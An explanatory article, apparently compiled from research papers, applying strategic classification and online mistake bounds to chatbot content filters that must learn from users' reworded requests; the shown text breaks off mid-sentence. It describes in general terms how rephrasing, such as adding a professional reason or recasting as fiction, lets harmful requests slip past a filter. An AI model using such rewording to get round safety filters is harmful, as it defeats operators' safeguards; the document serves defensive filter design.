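# Content filters that learn from users' rephrased requests

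## How users and a filter respond to each other

A chatbot's content filter decides which requests the chatbot answers and which it refuses. Users who meet a refusal, or expect one, often reword the request and try again. The filter's operator must then improve it using a log of these reworded requests, without knowing what people would have typed if there were no filter. Most methods for training a classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into classes, assume that the inputs don't depend on the rule. Here they do, because the same people will write different requests if the filter changes.

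Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how classifiers perform when people change their inputs to get the decision they want. Its usual examples are spam email, loan applications and school admissions. Researchers proved the results below for abstract inputs and tested some of them on spam. None of the proofs or tests involves a chatbot, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. In the papers, the "positive" class is the outcome the person wants, which for a chatbot's filter is an allowed request.

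### One round

In the online version of the problem, users arrive one at a time and the filter may change after each of them. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, describe a round with a spammer and a mail filter. With a chatbot in place of the mail server, it runs like this:

1. The operator deploys a filter.
2. A user arrives with an original request, the one he or she would type if there were no filter. Knowing the rule, the user chooses a submitted request, which may be the original or a reworded version of it.
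3. The filter receives only the submitted request, and allows or blocks it.
4. The true label arrives: the operator learns whether the request was in fact harmful.
5. If the filter was wrong, that counts as one mistake. The operator updates the filter, and the next user faces the new one.

The true label depends on what the user wants, so rewording the request does not change it. Chen and colleagues point out that a spammer gains nothing when an email gets through because it is no longer spam. The fourth step makes the operator's task easier than it would be on a real service, where someone would have to read the exchange to supply the label. A large service produces far more exchanges than reviewers can read.

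*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a March 2025 survey by Podimata, describes the usual assumption that the operator knows how much users value passing the filter and how hard it is for them to change an input, but never learns the original input and cannot work it out from the submitted input and the label. The operator also has no easy way to collect clean data first. Blocking everything for a week would leave users no reason to reword, but *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) explains that training on those requests fails in the online setting because users may arrive in any order, so the first week's requests may not resemble the second's.

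### What a user will do

Ahmadi and colleagues model a user who gains 1 from an answer and 0 from a refusal, minus a penalty of c for every unit of distance between the original request and the submitted one. For a chatbot, the penalty would cover the effort of rewording, lost meaning, and an answer that fits the real question less well. The user sends the version with the highest value after the penalty, which is the user's best response to the filter.

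If the original request already passes, sending it unchanged yields 1 and any change yields less, so the user leaves it alone. If it does not pass, sending it unchanged yields 0, while moving a distance d to a version that passes yields 1 − cd, which is worth doing only if d is at most 1/c. The user therefore looks for the nearest version that passes. If that version lies within 1/c, the user sends it, because moving any further would lower the payoff. If it lies beyond 1/c, the user does not reword at all, because a partial move would lower the payoff and still end in a refusal.

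The user's rephrasing budget is 1/c, the greatest distance they will move a request to get an answer. If the answer is worth v to them instead of 1, the budget is v/c, so people who badly want an answer will rephrase further to get it.

A user will reword a request by nearly the whole budget if the nearest passing version is just within it, but won't reword at all if that version is just outside it. A tiny shift in the filter can therefore change a submitted request a great deal, which makes learning harder. Some earlier work avoided this jump. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a 2018 paper by Dong and co-authors assumes that people want the highest score they can get, whether or not they pass, so their responses vary smoothly with the rule. The all-or-nothing version seems a better fit for a chatbot that either answers or refuses.

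### A filter with one score

Suppose each request has a harmlessness score between 0 and 1. Requests that score 0.5 or above are harmless, and the rest are harmful. Users can raise a request's score by at most 0.2 by rewording it, which corresponds to c = 5. The filter measures the submitted request's score and allows the request if the score is at or above a threshold.

| Original score | In truth | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
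|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | harmful | sends 0.25, blocked | sends 0.25, blocked |
| 0.35 | harmful | sends 0.50, allowed (mistake) | sends 0.35, blocked |
| 0.55 | harmless | sends 0.55, allowed | sends 0.70, allowed |
| 0.80 | harmless | sends 0.80, allowed | sends 0.80, allowed |

A threshold of 0.5 matches the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but it still lets some harmful ones through when users rephrase. The user at 0.35 needs to raise the score by 0.15 and can raise it by up to 0.2, so the request gets through. The same is true of every harmful request that starts at 0.3 or above.

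A threshold of 0.7 makes no errors, because every harmless request starts at 0.5 or above and can reach 0.7 through rewording, while harmful requests start too low to reach it. (For a user at exactly 0.5, rewording would use up the whole value of the answer. Ahmadi and colleagues adopt the convention that this user still rewords.) The filter works only because harmless users between 0.5 and 0.7 reword. If the answer is worth 1, the user at 0.55 gives up 0.75 of that value to get it, and a count of errors does not include this burden. Raising the threshold further would introduce errors. At 0.8, the filter would refuse every harmless request that starts below 0.6.

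Under the 0.7 filter, users leave requests that score below 0.5 or above 0.7 unchanged and rephrase those in between to score exactly 0.7. Rosenfeld's conference tutorial *Strategic ML* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which only inputs in a band just short of the boundary move, and they all move onto the boundary. An operator who sees a submitted score of 0.7 in the log can infer only that the original score was between 0.5 and 0.7.

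### Counting mistakes

A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of wrong decisions a learning filter makes, regardless of which users arrive or in what order. For example, an operator might start with a threshold of 0.5 and raise it by 0.05 each time a harmful request gets through. While the threshold is below 0.7, every harmless request can pass, so the only possible mistake is allowing a harmful one. After four mistakes the threshold reaches 0.7 and the mistakes stop, so the mistake bound is four, however many users there are. The operator never needs to see an original request, but the method relies on the filter having a single score, which leaves only one direction in which to correct.

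Often no useful bound of this kind exists, because every available filter makes some mistakes. The sensible question is then how much worse the operator did than the best fixed filter would have done, and the answer depends on which requests that fixed filter is supposed to have faced. Chen and colleagues define both versions:

- External regret is the operator's mistakes minus the fewest that any fixed filter would make on the same submitted requests.
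- Stackelberg regret is the operator's mistakes minus the fewest that any fixed filter would have made had users reworded in response to that filter. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other replies to it.

External regret can be zero even when Stackelberg regret is large. Suppose 100 users arrive, 50 with harmful requests that score 0.45 and 50 with harmless ones that score 0.55, and the operator uses a threshold of 0.6 throughout. All 100 users reword their requests to score exactly 0.6 and pass, so the filter makes 50 mistakes. External regret is zero because the submitted requests all have the same score, so any fixed threshold would allow or block all of them and make 50 mistakes either way. Stackelberg regret is 50 because, with a threshold of 0.7, the harmful requests could have reached only 0.65 while the harmless ones reached 0.7,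 and the filter would have made no mistakes.

Stackelberg regret is the measure that matters to an operator, because users would respond to any replacement filter too. Many standard learning methods have a guarantee on external regret instead, and Chen and colleagues proved that in some cases no method can do well on both. Their proof uses two candidate filters, A and B, four kinds of request that arrive with fixed probabilities, and users who can move their requests by 0.1. When users respond to the filter in place, A errs 20 per cent of the time and B errs 25 per cent, so A is the better filter to deploy. On the requests that users send to A, however, B would have erred only 5 per cent of the time, so an operator who keeps A accumulates external regret of 0.15 per user. Switching to B avoids this, because A would have erred on 90 per cent of the requests that users send to B, but it incurs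 Stackelberg regret of 0.05 per user. The conflict comes entirely from rewording, since a clear margin separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones in their original form.

Whether a mistake bound is possible depends on the setting. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) defines OPT as the number of mistakes the best fixed filter would make with users responding to it. In the realizable setting, OPT is zero. The one-score example is realizable because a threshold of 0.7 makes no mistakes, although a threshold of 0.5 does make mistakes, even though it divides the original requests correctly. In the agnostic setting, there may be no perfect filter. Suppose one harmful user at 0.45 has a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and so can reach 0.75, while a harmless user at 0.52 can reach 0.72. Any threshold low enough to let the harmless user through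 also lets the harmful user through, so OPT is at least 1.

### The guarantees for inputs that do not react

The yardstick for all of this is what learning methods achieve when nobody rewords anything. Two classical results matter most.

The halving algorithm works with a finite list of candidate filters, one of which is perfect. It classifies each request by a majority vote among the remaining candidates, then removes every candidate that was wrong once the true label arrives. Each time the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are removed, so N candidates allow at most log₂ N mistakes. (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang write the bound as ln N, which differs only by a constant factor.) With the 101 thresholds 0.00, 0.01, ..., 1.00, the algorithm makes at most six mistakes. In the agnostic setting, a weighted vote that reduces the weight of candidates that err, instead of removing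 them, keeps the total number of mistakes within a constant multiple of (OPT + ln N).

The perceptron, which dates from 1958, handles requests described by many numbers at once. It multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results, and allows the request if the total is zero or more. After blocking a harmless request, it adds the request's numbers to the weights; after allowing a harmful one, it subtracts them. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof of the guarantee that Novikoff found in 1962. If every request, seen as a point, lies within distance r of the origin, and some perfect linear filter has no request closer than ρ to its boundary (a margin of ρ), the perceptron makes at most r²/ρ² mistakes.

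The proof treats the list of weights as a vector and tracks its length. Each correction moves the vector at least ρ further in the direction of the perfect filter, so after M mistakes its length is at least Mρ. But corrections happen only when the current weights point the wrong way for the request being judged, so each one adds at most r² to the squared length, and the length is at most r√M. Together, these bounds give Mρ ≤ r√M, so M is at most r²/ρ². With r = 1 and a margin of ρ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes, regardless of how many users arrive or how many numbers describe a request. For cases where no linear filter is perfect, Mohri and Rostamizadeh give bounds that grow with how far the best one falls short.

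Both arguments assume that users don't change their requests in response to the filter. Halving eliminates candidate filters that misjudge the submitted text, but users would have submitted different text to those filters. The perceptron's proof requires a gap between harmful and harmless requests in the data it receives, but in the 100-user case above, rewording moved both kinds to the same point.

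### From spam filters to strategic classification

The idea of building the opponent's reply into the classifier began with spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) noted that spammers had learned to beat filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones, and that engineers answered each trick by rebuilding the filter by hand. They recast the problem as a game in which the spammer finds the changes that get a message through with the least effort, and makes them only if the gain exceeds the effort. This is the best response described above, apart from its units. Their filter then estimates how likely each incoming message is to be a disguised version of another message.

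Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter designed to anticipate spammers' changes on 2,412 genuine emails and 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody altered them. When simulated spammers could add up to 20 words per message, the standard filter missed all 481 and the new one missed 93. When spammers could only swap words for synonyms, which is closer to what a chatbot user does, the standard filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164. The improvement is large, but the test favoured the new filter because the spammers tailored their changes to the standard one and did not know it had been replaced. Dalvi and colleagues also let spammers and filter take turns adapting in the add-words version, and the two never reached a stable state. The filter came to treat the words spammers added as signs of spam, so spammers stopped using them. The filter then stopped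 treating those words as suspicious, and spammers began using them again.

Only spammers change their inputs in Dalvi's game. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Brückner and Scheffer, whose 2011 paper also considered spam, with one of the first versions in which the filter commits and the sender replies. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues then gave the problem its lasting form and name in *Strategic Classification* (2015). In their game, a Jury publishes a classifier, and a Contestant may alter an input at a cost before it is classified. Passing is worth +1 to the Contestant and failing −1, so the Contestant alters the input only when the cost is below 2. They regarded the earlier spam games as a poor model of admissions or lending because those games were zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas admitting a good student benefits both the student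 and the college. Similarly, a chatbot's operator should want most users to get through. Hardt's game, unlike Dalvi's, can therefore include the harmless users between 0.5 and 0.7 who reword their requests to pass a strict filter.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable". In the simplest case, each possible input has a number, and moving from one input to another costs the difference between their numbers, or nothing if the new number is lower. The one-score example is of this kind, because nobody benefits from lowering their score, so that move can be treated as costing nothing. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* recounts that the best classifier under such costs is always a threshold. The same paper objects that separable costs let at least one of any two inputs turn into the other at no cost, which seems unrealistic.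 This is hard to believe of two arbitrary sentences. Hardt and colleagues also proved that for general costs, even getting close to the best possible classifier is computationally intractable in the worst case.

They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using assumptions about how much a spammer loses by each change. Removing a link to malware, for instance, is a large loss because the message then serves no purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when these assumptions were well off and spammers did only a little gaming. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still takes the definition from Hardt and colleagues. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, however, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) reported that algorithms from the field were not in wide use, which they attributed to work that was mostly theoretical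 and relied on strong assumptions.

### What the model leaves out

For a chatbot, the most obvious simplification is reducing a request to a single score. Two rewordings may raise the score equally even though one keeps the question intact and the other ruins it. Levanon and Rosenfeld's approach is closer to text. They let inputs move within a learned representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, and measure the effort of a change there. They defend this for cases where the numbers correspond to real properties that people can change. The theory doesn't establish whether the distance between two sentences in such a representation tracks the effort of turning one into the other, which would have to be tested. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang don't use distance and instead list which inputs can become which others.

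Rosenfeld's tutorial lists the standard assumptions: users know the classifier and choose perfectly; the effort of changing an input is fixed, uniform and known to all; users respond independently of each other; and there is only one round. A user who doesn't know the rule, tries four wordings and then copies a fifth from a forum violates most of these assumptions.

A deeper difficulty is that the standard model assumes users want to pass the filter, whatever the correct decision is. Rosenfeld contrasts them with users who want the correct decision, as the operator does. Many people who reword a request to a chatbot are surely of the second kind, because they are explaining a first wording that was ambiguous. For example, a nurse might ask about lethal doses of a common painkiller, be refused, and add that she works on a ward that treats overdoses. If that is true, her submitted request is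 better evidence than her original one, which reverses the usual relation between the two. In the worked example, suppose her first wording scored 0.45 only because it was unclear, and the fuller one scores 0.65, the highest score she can reach by rewording. The filter would then wrongly refuse her at the threshold of 0.7, which made no errors when original scores were accurate.

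## Updating a linear filter from reworded requests

When a filter relies on a single score, the operator corrects it by moving a threshold. A linear filter such as the perceptron has a weight for each feature, or number that describes a request. After a mistake, the operator must decide which weights to change and by how much, and the only evidence is the submitted request, which may differ from the original. Ahmadi and colleagues solved this problem for an operator who knows the users' rephrasing budget. Later papers reduced how much users have to reword their requests and how many labels the operator has to collect.

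### How the ordinary perceptron gets stuck

The ordinary perceptron can fail with only three users and two features. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, each user can move a request a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. User A has a harmful request at (−1, 0), user B has a harmless one at (0, −1), and user C has a harmful one at (−0.5, −1).

A arrives first and passes because all the weights are zero. The operator subtracts A's request, which changes the weights to (1, 0). The filter now allows any request whose first number is at least zero. B passes without rewording. C is exactly 0.5 short, so C rewords to (0, −1) and passes too. To correct that mistake, the operator subtracts (0, −1), and the weights become (1, 1). When B returns, B's request is 0.71 from the boundary, too far to move, so the filter blocks it. The operator adds (0, −1), and the weights return to (1, 0). If B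 and C keep taking turns, the filter misclassifies every request they make from then on.

A filter with weights of (1, 0.5) would be good because B is 0.45 from the boundary and can reach it, while A and C are 0.89 away and cannot. The perceptron never learns these weights because C's disguised request and B's genuine one are the same point with opposite labels, so each correction cancels the previous one.

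Ahmadi and colleagues show that the perceptron above can still fail when its fixed threshold of zero is replaced by an adjustable one. The standard way to make the threshold adjustable is to give every request an extra feature that always equals 1, so that the weight on this feature acts as the threshold. In their example, the requests differ in only one number, and the budget is again 0.5. The harmful requests are at −1 and 0.5, and the harmless one is at 1. After a first mistake on the request at −1, the filter passes only requests that score at least 1. The harmful user at 0.5 rewords to reach 1 and passes, and the correction produces a filter that blocks everything. That filter blocks the harmless user, and the next correction restores the old filter. A threshold of 1.2 would have classified all three users correctly, since the harmless one can reach 1.5 and the harmful ones can get no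 further than 1.

### The strategic perceptron

The repaired algorithm, which Ahmadi and colleagues call the strategic perceptron, needs a little notation. Let w be the list of weights, |w| its length as a vector, and α the rephrasing budget (1/c in the earlier notation). A request's score is its weighted total divided by |w|. This measures how far the request lies from the line where the total is zero, in the same units as the budget. The algorithm then runs as follows:

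1. Start with all weights at zero and allow everything until a harmful request gets through. Nobody has had a reason to reword yet, so subtract that request from the weights as it stands.
2. From then on, allow a request only if its score is at least α.
3. After blocking a harmless request, add the submitted request to the weights.
4. After allowing a harmful request that scored more than α, subtract the submitted request.
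5. After allowing a harmful request that scored exactly α, move it back by a distance α, directly against the weights, and subtract the resulting point. This is the surrogate point.

The raised threshold works for the same reason as the 0.7 threshold in the one-score example. The filter allows exactly the users whose original requests score zero or more, as an ordinary filter would if nobody reworded their requests.

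The surrogate stands in for the original request, which the operator can't see. Users change a request by the smallest amount that works, which moves it along the direction of the weights to a score of exactly α. A request with any other score is unchanged. One that scores α has probably moved, and the operator knows the direction but not the distance. The algorithm assumes the largest possible move. If the actual move was smaller, the surrogate for a harmful request is only farther inside the harmful region than the original was.

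In the example with A, B and C, the raised threshold is enough on its own. After the mistake on A, the weights are (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. B moves to (0.5, −1) and passes. C would have to move by 1 to pass, which exceeds its budget of 0.5, so it does not move and the filter makes no further mistakes. The next three users, also with a budget of 0.5, require every kind of correction.

| Original request | Submitted request | Score and decision | Correction | New weights |
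|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), harmful | (−1, 0) | no weights yet, allowed | subtract (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.2, −1), harmful | (0.5, −1) | 0.5, allowed | subtract the surrogate (0, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (−0.4, 0.3), harmless | (−0.4, 0.3) | −0.07, blocked | add (−0.4, 0.3) | (0.6, 1.3) |

In the second row, the operator sees a harmful request at (0.5, −1), exactly on the threshold, and moves it back by 0.5 to (0, −1). The user actually started at (0.2, −1), so the surrogate overshoots by 0.2. In the third row, the harmless user is 0.57 short of the threshold and can't reach it. Under the final weights, that user scores 0.10 and can reword to reach 0.5, while the two harmful users score −0.42 and −0.82 and cannot. The filter makes no more mistakes on these three users, however often they return.

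### The mistake bound

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the strategic perceptron makes at most (r + α)²/ρ² mistakes. As before, r is the distance from the origin to the farthest original request, and ρ is the margin of a perfect filter whose boundary passes through the origin. When nobody can reword, α = 0 and the bound is the ordinary r²/ρ². With r = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes without rewording and 144 with a rewording budget α of 0.2. The paper assumes that α is no larger than r, so rewording can at most quadruple the limit.

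The budget may be much larger than the margin. For the three users in the table, the best margin is about 0.21 and the budget is 0.5. The limit is 52 mistakes, and the filter made three.

The proof follows the one for the ordinary perceptron, which compares how far the weight vector has moved towards the perfect filter with how long the vector has become. When users reword their requests, the usual bounds on both quantities may no longer hold.

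First, a correction adds little to the length of the weights only if the current weights give the wrong sign to the score of the point that the operator adds or subtracts, or score it zero. No submitted request can score strictly between 0 and α, because a user who starts there rewords to reach α. A harmless request that the filter blocks must therefore score zero or less. A harmful request that it allows scores at least α, and if it scores exactly α, its surrogate scores zero. The condition therefore holds for every correction. Since the points lie within r + α of the origin, each correction adds at most (r + α)² to the squared length.

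Progress towards the perfect filter depends on the surrogates staying on the correct side of its boundary. If the current weights are within 90 degrees of the perfect ones, moving a request back along the current weights can't raise its score under the perfect filter. A harmful user moves a request forward by at most α and the operator moves it back by α, so the surrogate is never ahead of the original request. Harmless requests need no surrogate because rewording only moves them forward, which can't lower their score under the perfect filter. Each correction therefore gains at least ρ in the direction of the perfect weights, which keeps the current weights within 90 degrees for the next round. After M mistakes, Mρ ≤ (r + α)√M, so M ≤ ((r + α)/ρ)².

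The restriction to boundaries through the origin matters more here than usual because adding an extra feature, the normal way to remove it, does not work. Ahmadi and colleagues instead search for a new origin. The operator allows everything until a harmful request turns up, then blocks everything until a harmless one does. The true boundary must cross the line between these two requests, so the operator tries points along that line, half a margin apart, as the new origin. The operator moves to the next point whenever the number of mistakes exceeds the theoretical limit for a good choice. The overall mistake bound becomes 16r(2r + α)²/ρ³. With the same r, ρ and α as before, that is 77,440 mistakes instead of 144. This is a worst-case limit rather than a forecast, but it is far too loose to reassure an operator. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the ρ³ can be reduced to ρ².

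### When each feature has its own price

Under a Euclidean cost, a user can change every feature at once in the ideal proportions. Under a weighted L1 cost, each feature has its own cost per unit of change, and the total cost is the sum across features. For a chatbot, a claim of professional purpose might be easy to add, while dropping the name of a dangerous substance might ruin the question. The user's best response is then to change only the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost.

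This creates two difficulties. If changing either of two features would improve a request's score by the same amount for the same effort, the operator can't tell which one the user changed. And if the current filter puts a negative weight on a feature that the perfect filter counts as evidence that a request is harmless, users will lower that feature, and raising it again to undo the change would move a harmful request towards the perfect filter's harmless side.

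Ahmadi and colleagues deal with both, but they have to assume that the perfect filter gives no feature a negative weight, so more of any feature is never a bad sign. After each update, the operator resets negative weights to zero and breaks ties by adding a tiny amount to the weight of one of the features that raise the score most for a given cost. The threshold becomes the largest rise in score that a user can get by changing a single feature. The bound is now (1 + (d + 1)(r + α)²)/ρ², where d is the number of features and α is the largest change that a user would make to any one of them. With the earlier numbers and 100 features, this comes to 14,644 mistakes, whereas the Euclidean bound doesn't depend on the number of features. One advantage of L1 costs is that the extra fixed feature works again, so a boundary away from the origin doesn't bring in the cubic bound.

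### Fewer mistakes is not less rewording

The strategic perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake, so once it stops making mistakes, it keeps its current filter, even if harmless users must reword their requests every time. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) set out to fix this in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*.

They give an example with harmless requests at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), harmful ones at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and a budget of 0.5. With weights of (0, 1) and the raised threshold, every harmless request scores 1 and nobody rewords. Weights of (1, 2) also give the right decision for everyone, but the user at (−1, 1) scores only 0.45 and has to reword on every visit. The strategic perceptron can easily reach these weights. If the user at (1, −1) arrives first, the weights become (−1, 1). If the user at (2, 1)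 comes next, the filter blocks that request and the weights become (1, 2). The filter then makes no more mistakes, so its weights stop changing and the user at (−1, 1) has to keep rewording forever. Shen and colleagues confirm that the strategic perceptron is not guaranteed in general to cause only finitely many rewordings, or to reach the filter with the largest margin.

Their main algorithm aims for that filter directly. After every request, whether or not the decision was right, the operator stores the submitted request or its surrogate. The next filter is the one with the largest margin over everything stored so far, with its threshold raised by the budget. A short opening phase, in which the operator allows or blocks everything until one request of each kind has arrived, costs at most two mistakes. (Users have the same payoffs as in Hardt's game, so their budget is 2/c.)

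The number of mistakes is finite whenever the original requests have any margin, even if the boundary does not pass through the origin. Each mistake shrinks the largest margin available on the stored points by at least a fixed factor, but the surrogates never reduce it below the margin of the original requests. With r = 1, a margin of 0.1 and a Euclidean budget of 0.2, the bound is about 2,860 mistakes, compared with the strategic perceptron's bound of 144 when the boundary passes through the origin and 77,440 otherwise.

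The number of times harmful users reword is also finite under this algorithm, because each harmful user who rewords gets through and so causes a mistake. To show the same for harmless users, Shen and colleagues need the margin to exceed the budget. If users are also drawn independently from a fixed population, the filter converges with probability one to the largest-margin filter for the original requests, but the proof gives no rate of convergence.

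This condition is strict. When the margin exceeds the budget, no harmful user could reach even an unraised boundary, and every harmless user already clears the raised one. The guarantee on rewording thus covers only populations in which rewording would cause an ideal filter no trouble. The condition is still needed, because when the margin is smaller than the budget, every linear filter either misjudges someone or leaves someone with a reason to reword, as with the three users in the table above.

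The algorithm works with many ways of measuring distance, but its proof requires a strictly convex norm, which excludes L1. It must also solve a larger problem each round as the number of stored requests grows. A version that needs less computation takes a single step towards the solution each round. When distance is Euclidean, this version is still guaranteed to make finitely many mistakes and, if the margin is large enough, to converge and cause finitely many rewordings, but without explicit bounds. In tests on synthetic data and on data from a lending platform, the full algorithm generally made fewer mistakes, caused less rewording and came closer to the largest-margin filter than the generalised strategic perceptron, even though its bound is looser.

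### Wrong labels and missing ones

All these results assume that some linear filter agrees with every label. A single exception can be enough to make the strategic perceptron fail, as another example from Ahmadi and colleagues shows. The budget is 5, and the first request is a harmful one at (4, 3). The best filter, with weights of (1, 0), misjudges only this request. The operator subtracts the request from the current weights, which become (−4, −3) and point more than 90 degrees away from the best ones. Using surrogates now makes the problem worse. A harmful request at (−1, −7), which nobody has reworded, scores exactly 5, so the operator replaces it with a surrogate at (3, −4), on the harmless side of the best filter's boundary. Four users then arrive in an endless rotation, and the filter misjudges all four every time.

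Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025), in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, avoid the problem by dropping surrogates and learning only from blocked requests. They keep the raised threshold. Under the model, people reword a request only if the new version will pass, so every blocked request is in its original form. The algorithm is "active", meaning that it chooses which labels to request. It asks a reviewer about a blocked request only if the request's direction puts it in a narrow band on the harmful side of the zero line, where a label is most informative. If the reviewer finds the request harmful, the weights stay the same. If it was harmless, the update flips the sign of the request's score and keeps the length of the weights at 1. (The printed rule has a plus sign where this property requires a minus.) The band narrows in stages, and each stage halves the angle between the current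 weights and the best ones.

Balcan and Beyhaghi use symmetry to justify ignoring the allowed requests, which include every harmful request that got through. They assume that original requests are spread evenly through a ball centred on the origin and that the best boundary passes through its centre. Every wrongly allowed request then has a mirror image that the filter wrongly blocks, and both give the same information about how to correct the filter.

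Let ε be the share of users on whom the learned filter may disagree with the best linear one. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to d ln(1/ε), apart from slowly growing logarithmic terms. Tightening the target from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies this main term by only 1.5, but the number of requests the operator must see rises about fifteenfold. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best filter also grows roughly as d ln(1/ε). The theorem gives these growth rates but not their constant factors, so an operator can't use it to work out how many reviewers to hire.

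The algorithm tolerates little noise. The share of labels that disagree with the best linear filter must be at most a constant times ε/(ln d + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)), where d is the number of features, ε is the target error and δ is the accepted chance that the procedure fails. With 100 features, a target error of 1 per cent and δ of 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.1 per cent times the unstated constant. The learned filter therefore can't be expected to match the best one more closely than the labels do.

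Balcan and Beyhaghi present this as the answer to an open problem about noise posed by Ahmadi and colleagues, but it answers an easier version. Ahmadi and colleagues allowed users to arrive in any order, including the least favourable, whereas here they arrive at random from an evenly spread population. The result also holds, with weaker constants, for populations that are somewhat uneven from one direction to another. But because the boundary between harmful and harmless requests passes through the centre of an evenly filled ball, half of all original requests are harmful. A chatbot with mostly harmless users would have few wrongly allowed requests and many wrongly blocked ones, or the reverse, and the mirror-image argument would fail. Real services also lack labels for other reasons, which affect the choice of an updating method.

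### Would text fit?

None of the three papers tests its algorithm on text. The natural way to apply these algorithms to a chatbot would be to run a linear filter on a language model's embedding (its learned representation) of each request. The guarantees would then hold only if embeddings of real requests met the assumptions about separability and the effort of rewording.

Separability fails if the label depends on what the user intends. Two people can type the same question about lethal doses of a painkiller, one to treat an overdose and the other to cause one. Their requests have the same embedding but opposite labels, so the margin is zero. If the operator labels the wording instead of the intention, rewording a request can change its label, but the theory assumes that the label stays fixed. The operator would have to find a kind of harm for which the intention is clear from the original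 wording and stays the same when the user rewords the request. Requests for working malware may come closer to this than questions about medicine.

Even when a margin exists, a small one can allow many mistakes. If the embeddings have length 1, the budget is 0.2 and the boundary passes through the origin, a margin of 0.02 allows up to 3,600 mistakes. The operator can't measure the margin without the original requests, which it doesn't have.

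The algorithm assumes that the effort of rewording a request is proportional to the distance between the two embeddings, at the same rate in every direction, and that users have nearly the same limit on effort. Ahmadi and colleagues can handle known limits that differ by up to half the margin, but unknown limits need a further algorithm. Users must also be able to find a wording at precisely the point they want. But there are only so many ways to phrase a question, so the nearest wording that passes will usually score somewhat above the threshold. The algorithm would then treat a disguised harmful request as an original one and use it without a surrogate.

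The operator can easily repair that fault by moving every harmful request that got through back by α, wherever it scored. The proof still holds as long as users move along the direction of the weights. It is harder to help a harmless user who starts within reach of the threshold but finds no wording that gets there, because this user's blocked request scores between 0 and α, which the proof assumes never happens.

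A rewording is also unlikely to move an embedding only in the direction of the weights. Recasting a question as fiction changes its genre, length and tone as well as its apparent harmfulness. If the embedding also moved in other directions, the operator will move it back along the wrong line, and the surrogate may land on the wrong side of the best boundary. Switching to L1 costs doesn't help, because a user can't adjust a single coordinate of an embedding, and there is no reason to think that a larger value in each coordinate indicates a safer request.

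An operator can check some of this without seeing any original requests. If the model is right, the scores of submitted requests should pile up at the threshold and leave an empty gap of width α just below it. If the log has many scores in the gap, either the budget is smaller than the operator thinks or users can't move their requests as the theory assumes. To check the direction of movement, the operator can run a small experiment in which volunteers reword blocked requests until they pass, then compare the change in each embedding with the filter's weights. If the changes mostly point in a different direction from the weights, surrogate points have no sound basis for that filter, even if the gap in the log is empty.

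## Mistake bounds when requests can be reworded in many ways

The strategic perceptron relies on users moving a request a limited distance in a known direction, which poorly describes how people reword text. A more general model replaces distance with a list of which texts a user can turn into which others.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang call this list a manipulation graph. Each node is a possible request, and an edge joins two requests if a user who would have written one is willing to send the other to get an answer. If rewording takes several steps, the operator draws an edge if the total effort is no more than the user will accept. The maximum degree, D, is the largest number of rewordings available for any one request. The operator knows the graph and starts with a list of N candidate filters. The theorems hold for any graph, but none of the papers builds one for text, so the chatbot examples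 here are illustrations.

As before, users reword a request only if the filter would block the original and allow the new version. So the filter wrongly refuses a harmless user only when it blocks the original and all its rewordings, and it wrongly answers a harmful user when it allows the original or any rewording.

Unless stated otherwise, the mistake bounds below are for deterministic methods, in which the log so far determines the next filter. Filters drawn at random behave differently.

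### Why halving fails

Suppose a short question has D longer versions, each giving a different reason for asking. A user can add any one reason to the short question, or cut a longer version back to the short one. Swapping one reason for another would take both steps, which is more effort than the answer is worth. Each of D candidate filters allows a different longer version and blocks everything else. If the candidate that allows reason 7 is perfect, then users who start with the short question or with reason 7 must be harmless, and users who start with any other reason must be harmful.

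Halving takes a majority vote of the candidate filters. Each longer version of the question is accepted by only one candidate, and the short question by none, so the vote blocks them all. A harmless user who arrives with the short question finds that no version passes, sends it unchanged and is refused. No candidate was wrong about this user, because under any single candidate the user would have added the reason it accepts and passed. The operator also can't remove candidates for blocking the submitted text, since they all block it, including the perfect one. With no candidate removed, the same mistake recurs every time such a user arrives.

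An obvious repair, voting on what would happen after rewording, still leaves the operator unable to tell which candidate made a mistake. Every candidate would end up admitting a user who starts with the short question, so the vote now allows that question. It still blocks the longer versions because, for each reason, only one candidate would admit a user who starts with it. Harmful users respond by cutting their text back to the short question. If one of them started with reason 12, only candidate 12 was wrong about that user, but the log shows just the short question, which could have come from several longer versions.

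Ahmadi, Blum and Yang rule out the further repair of looking for a filter that admits only the users this second vote is meant to admit. No such filter exists here, because someone who starts with a longer version of the question can submit any text that the user with the short question can.

### A vote that leans towards allowing

In this example, a filter that blocks all the reasons can go on refusing harmless users with the short question and never learn which candidate is right. If it allows the reasons instead, those users get through, and a harmful user who passes with a reason attached rules out the candidate that accepts it. The algorithm in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* therefore allows a request on much less than a majority:

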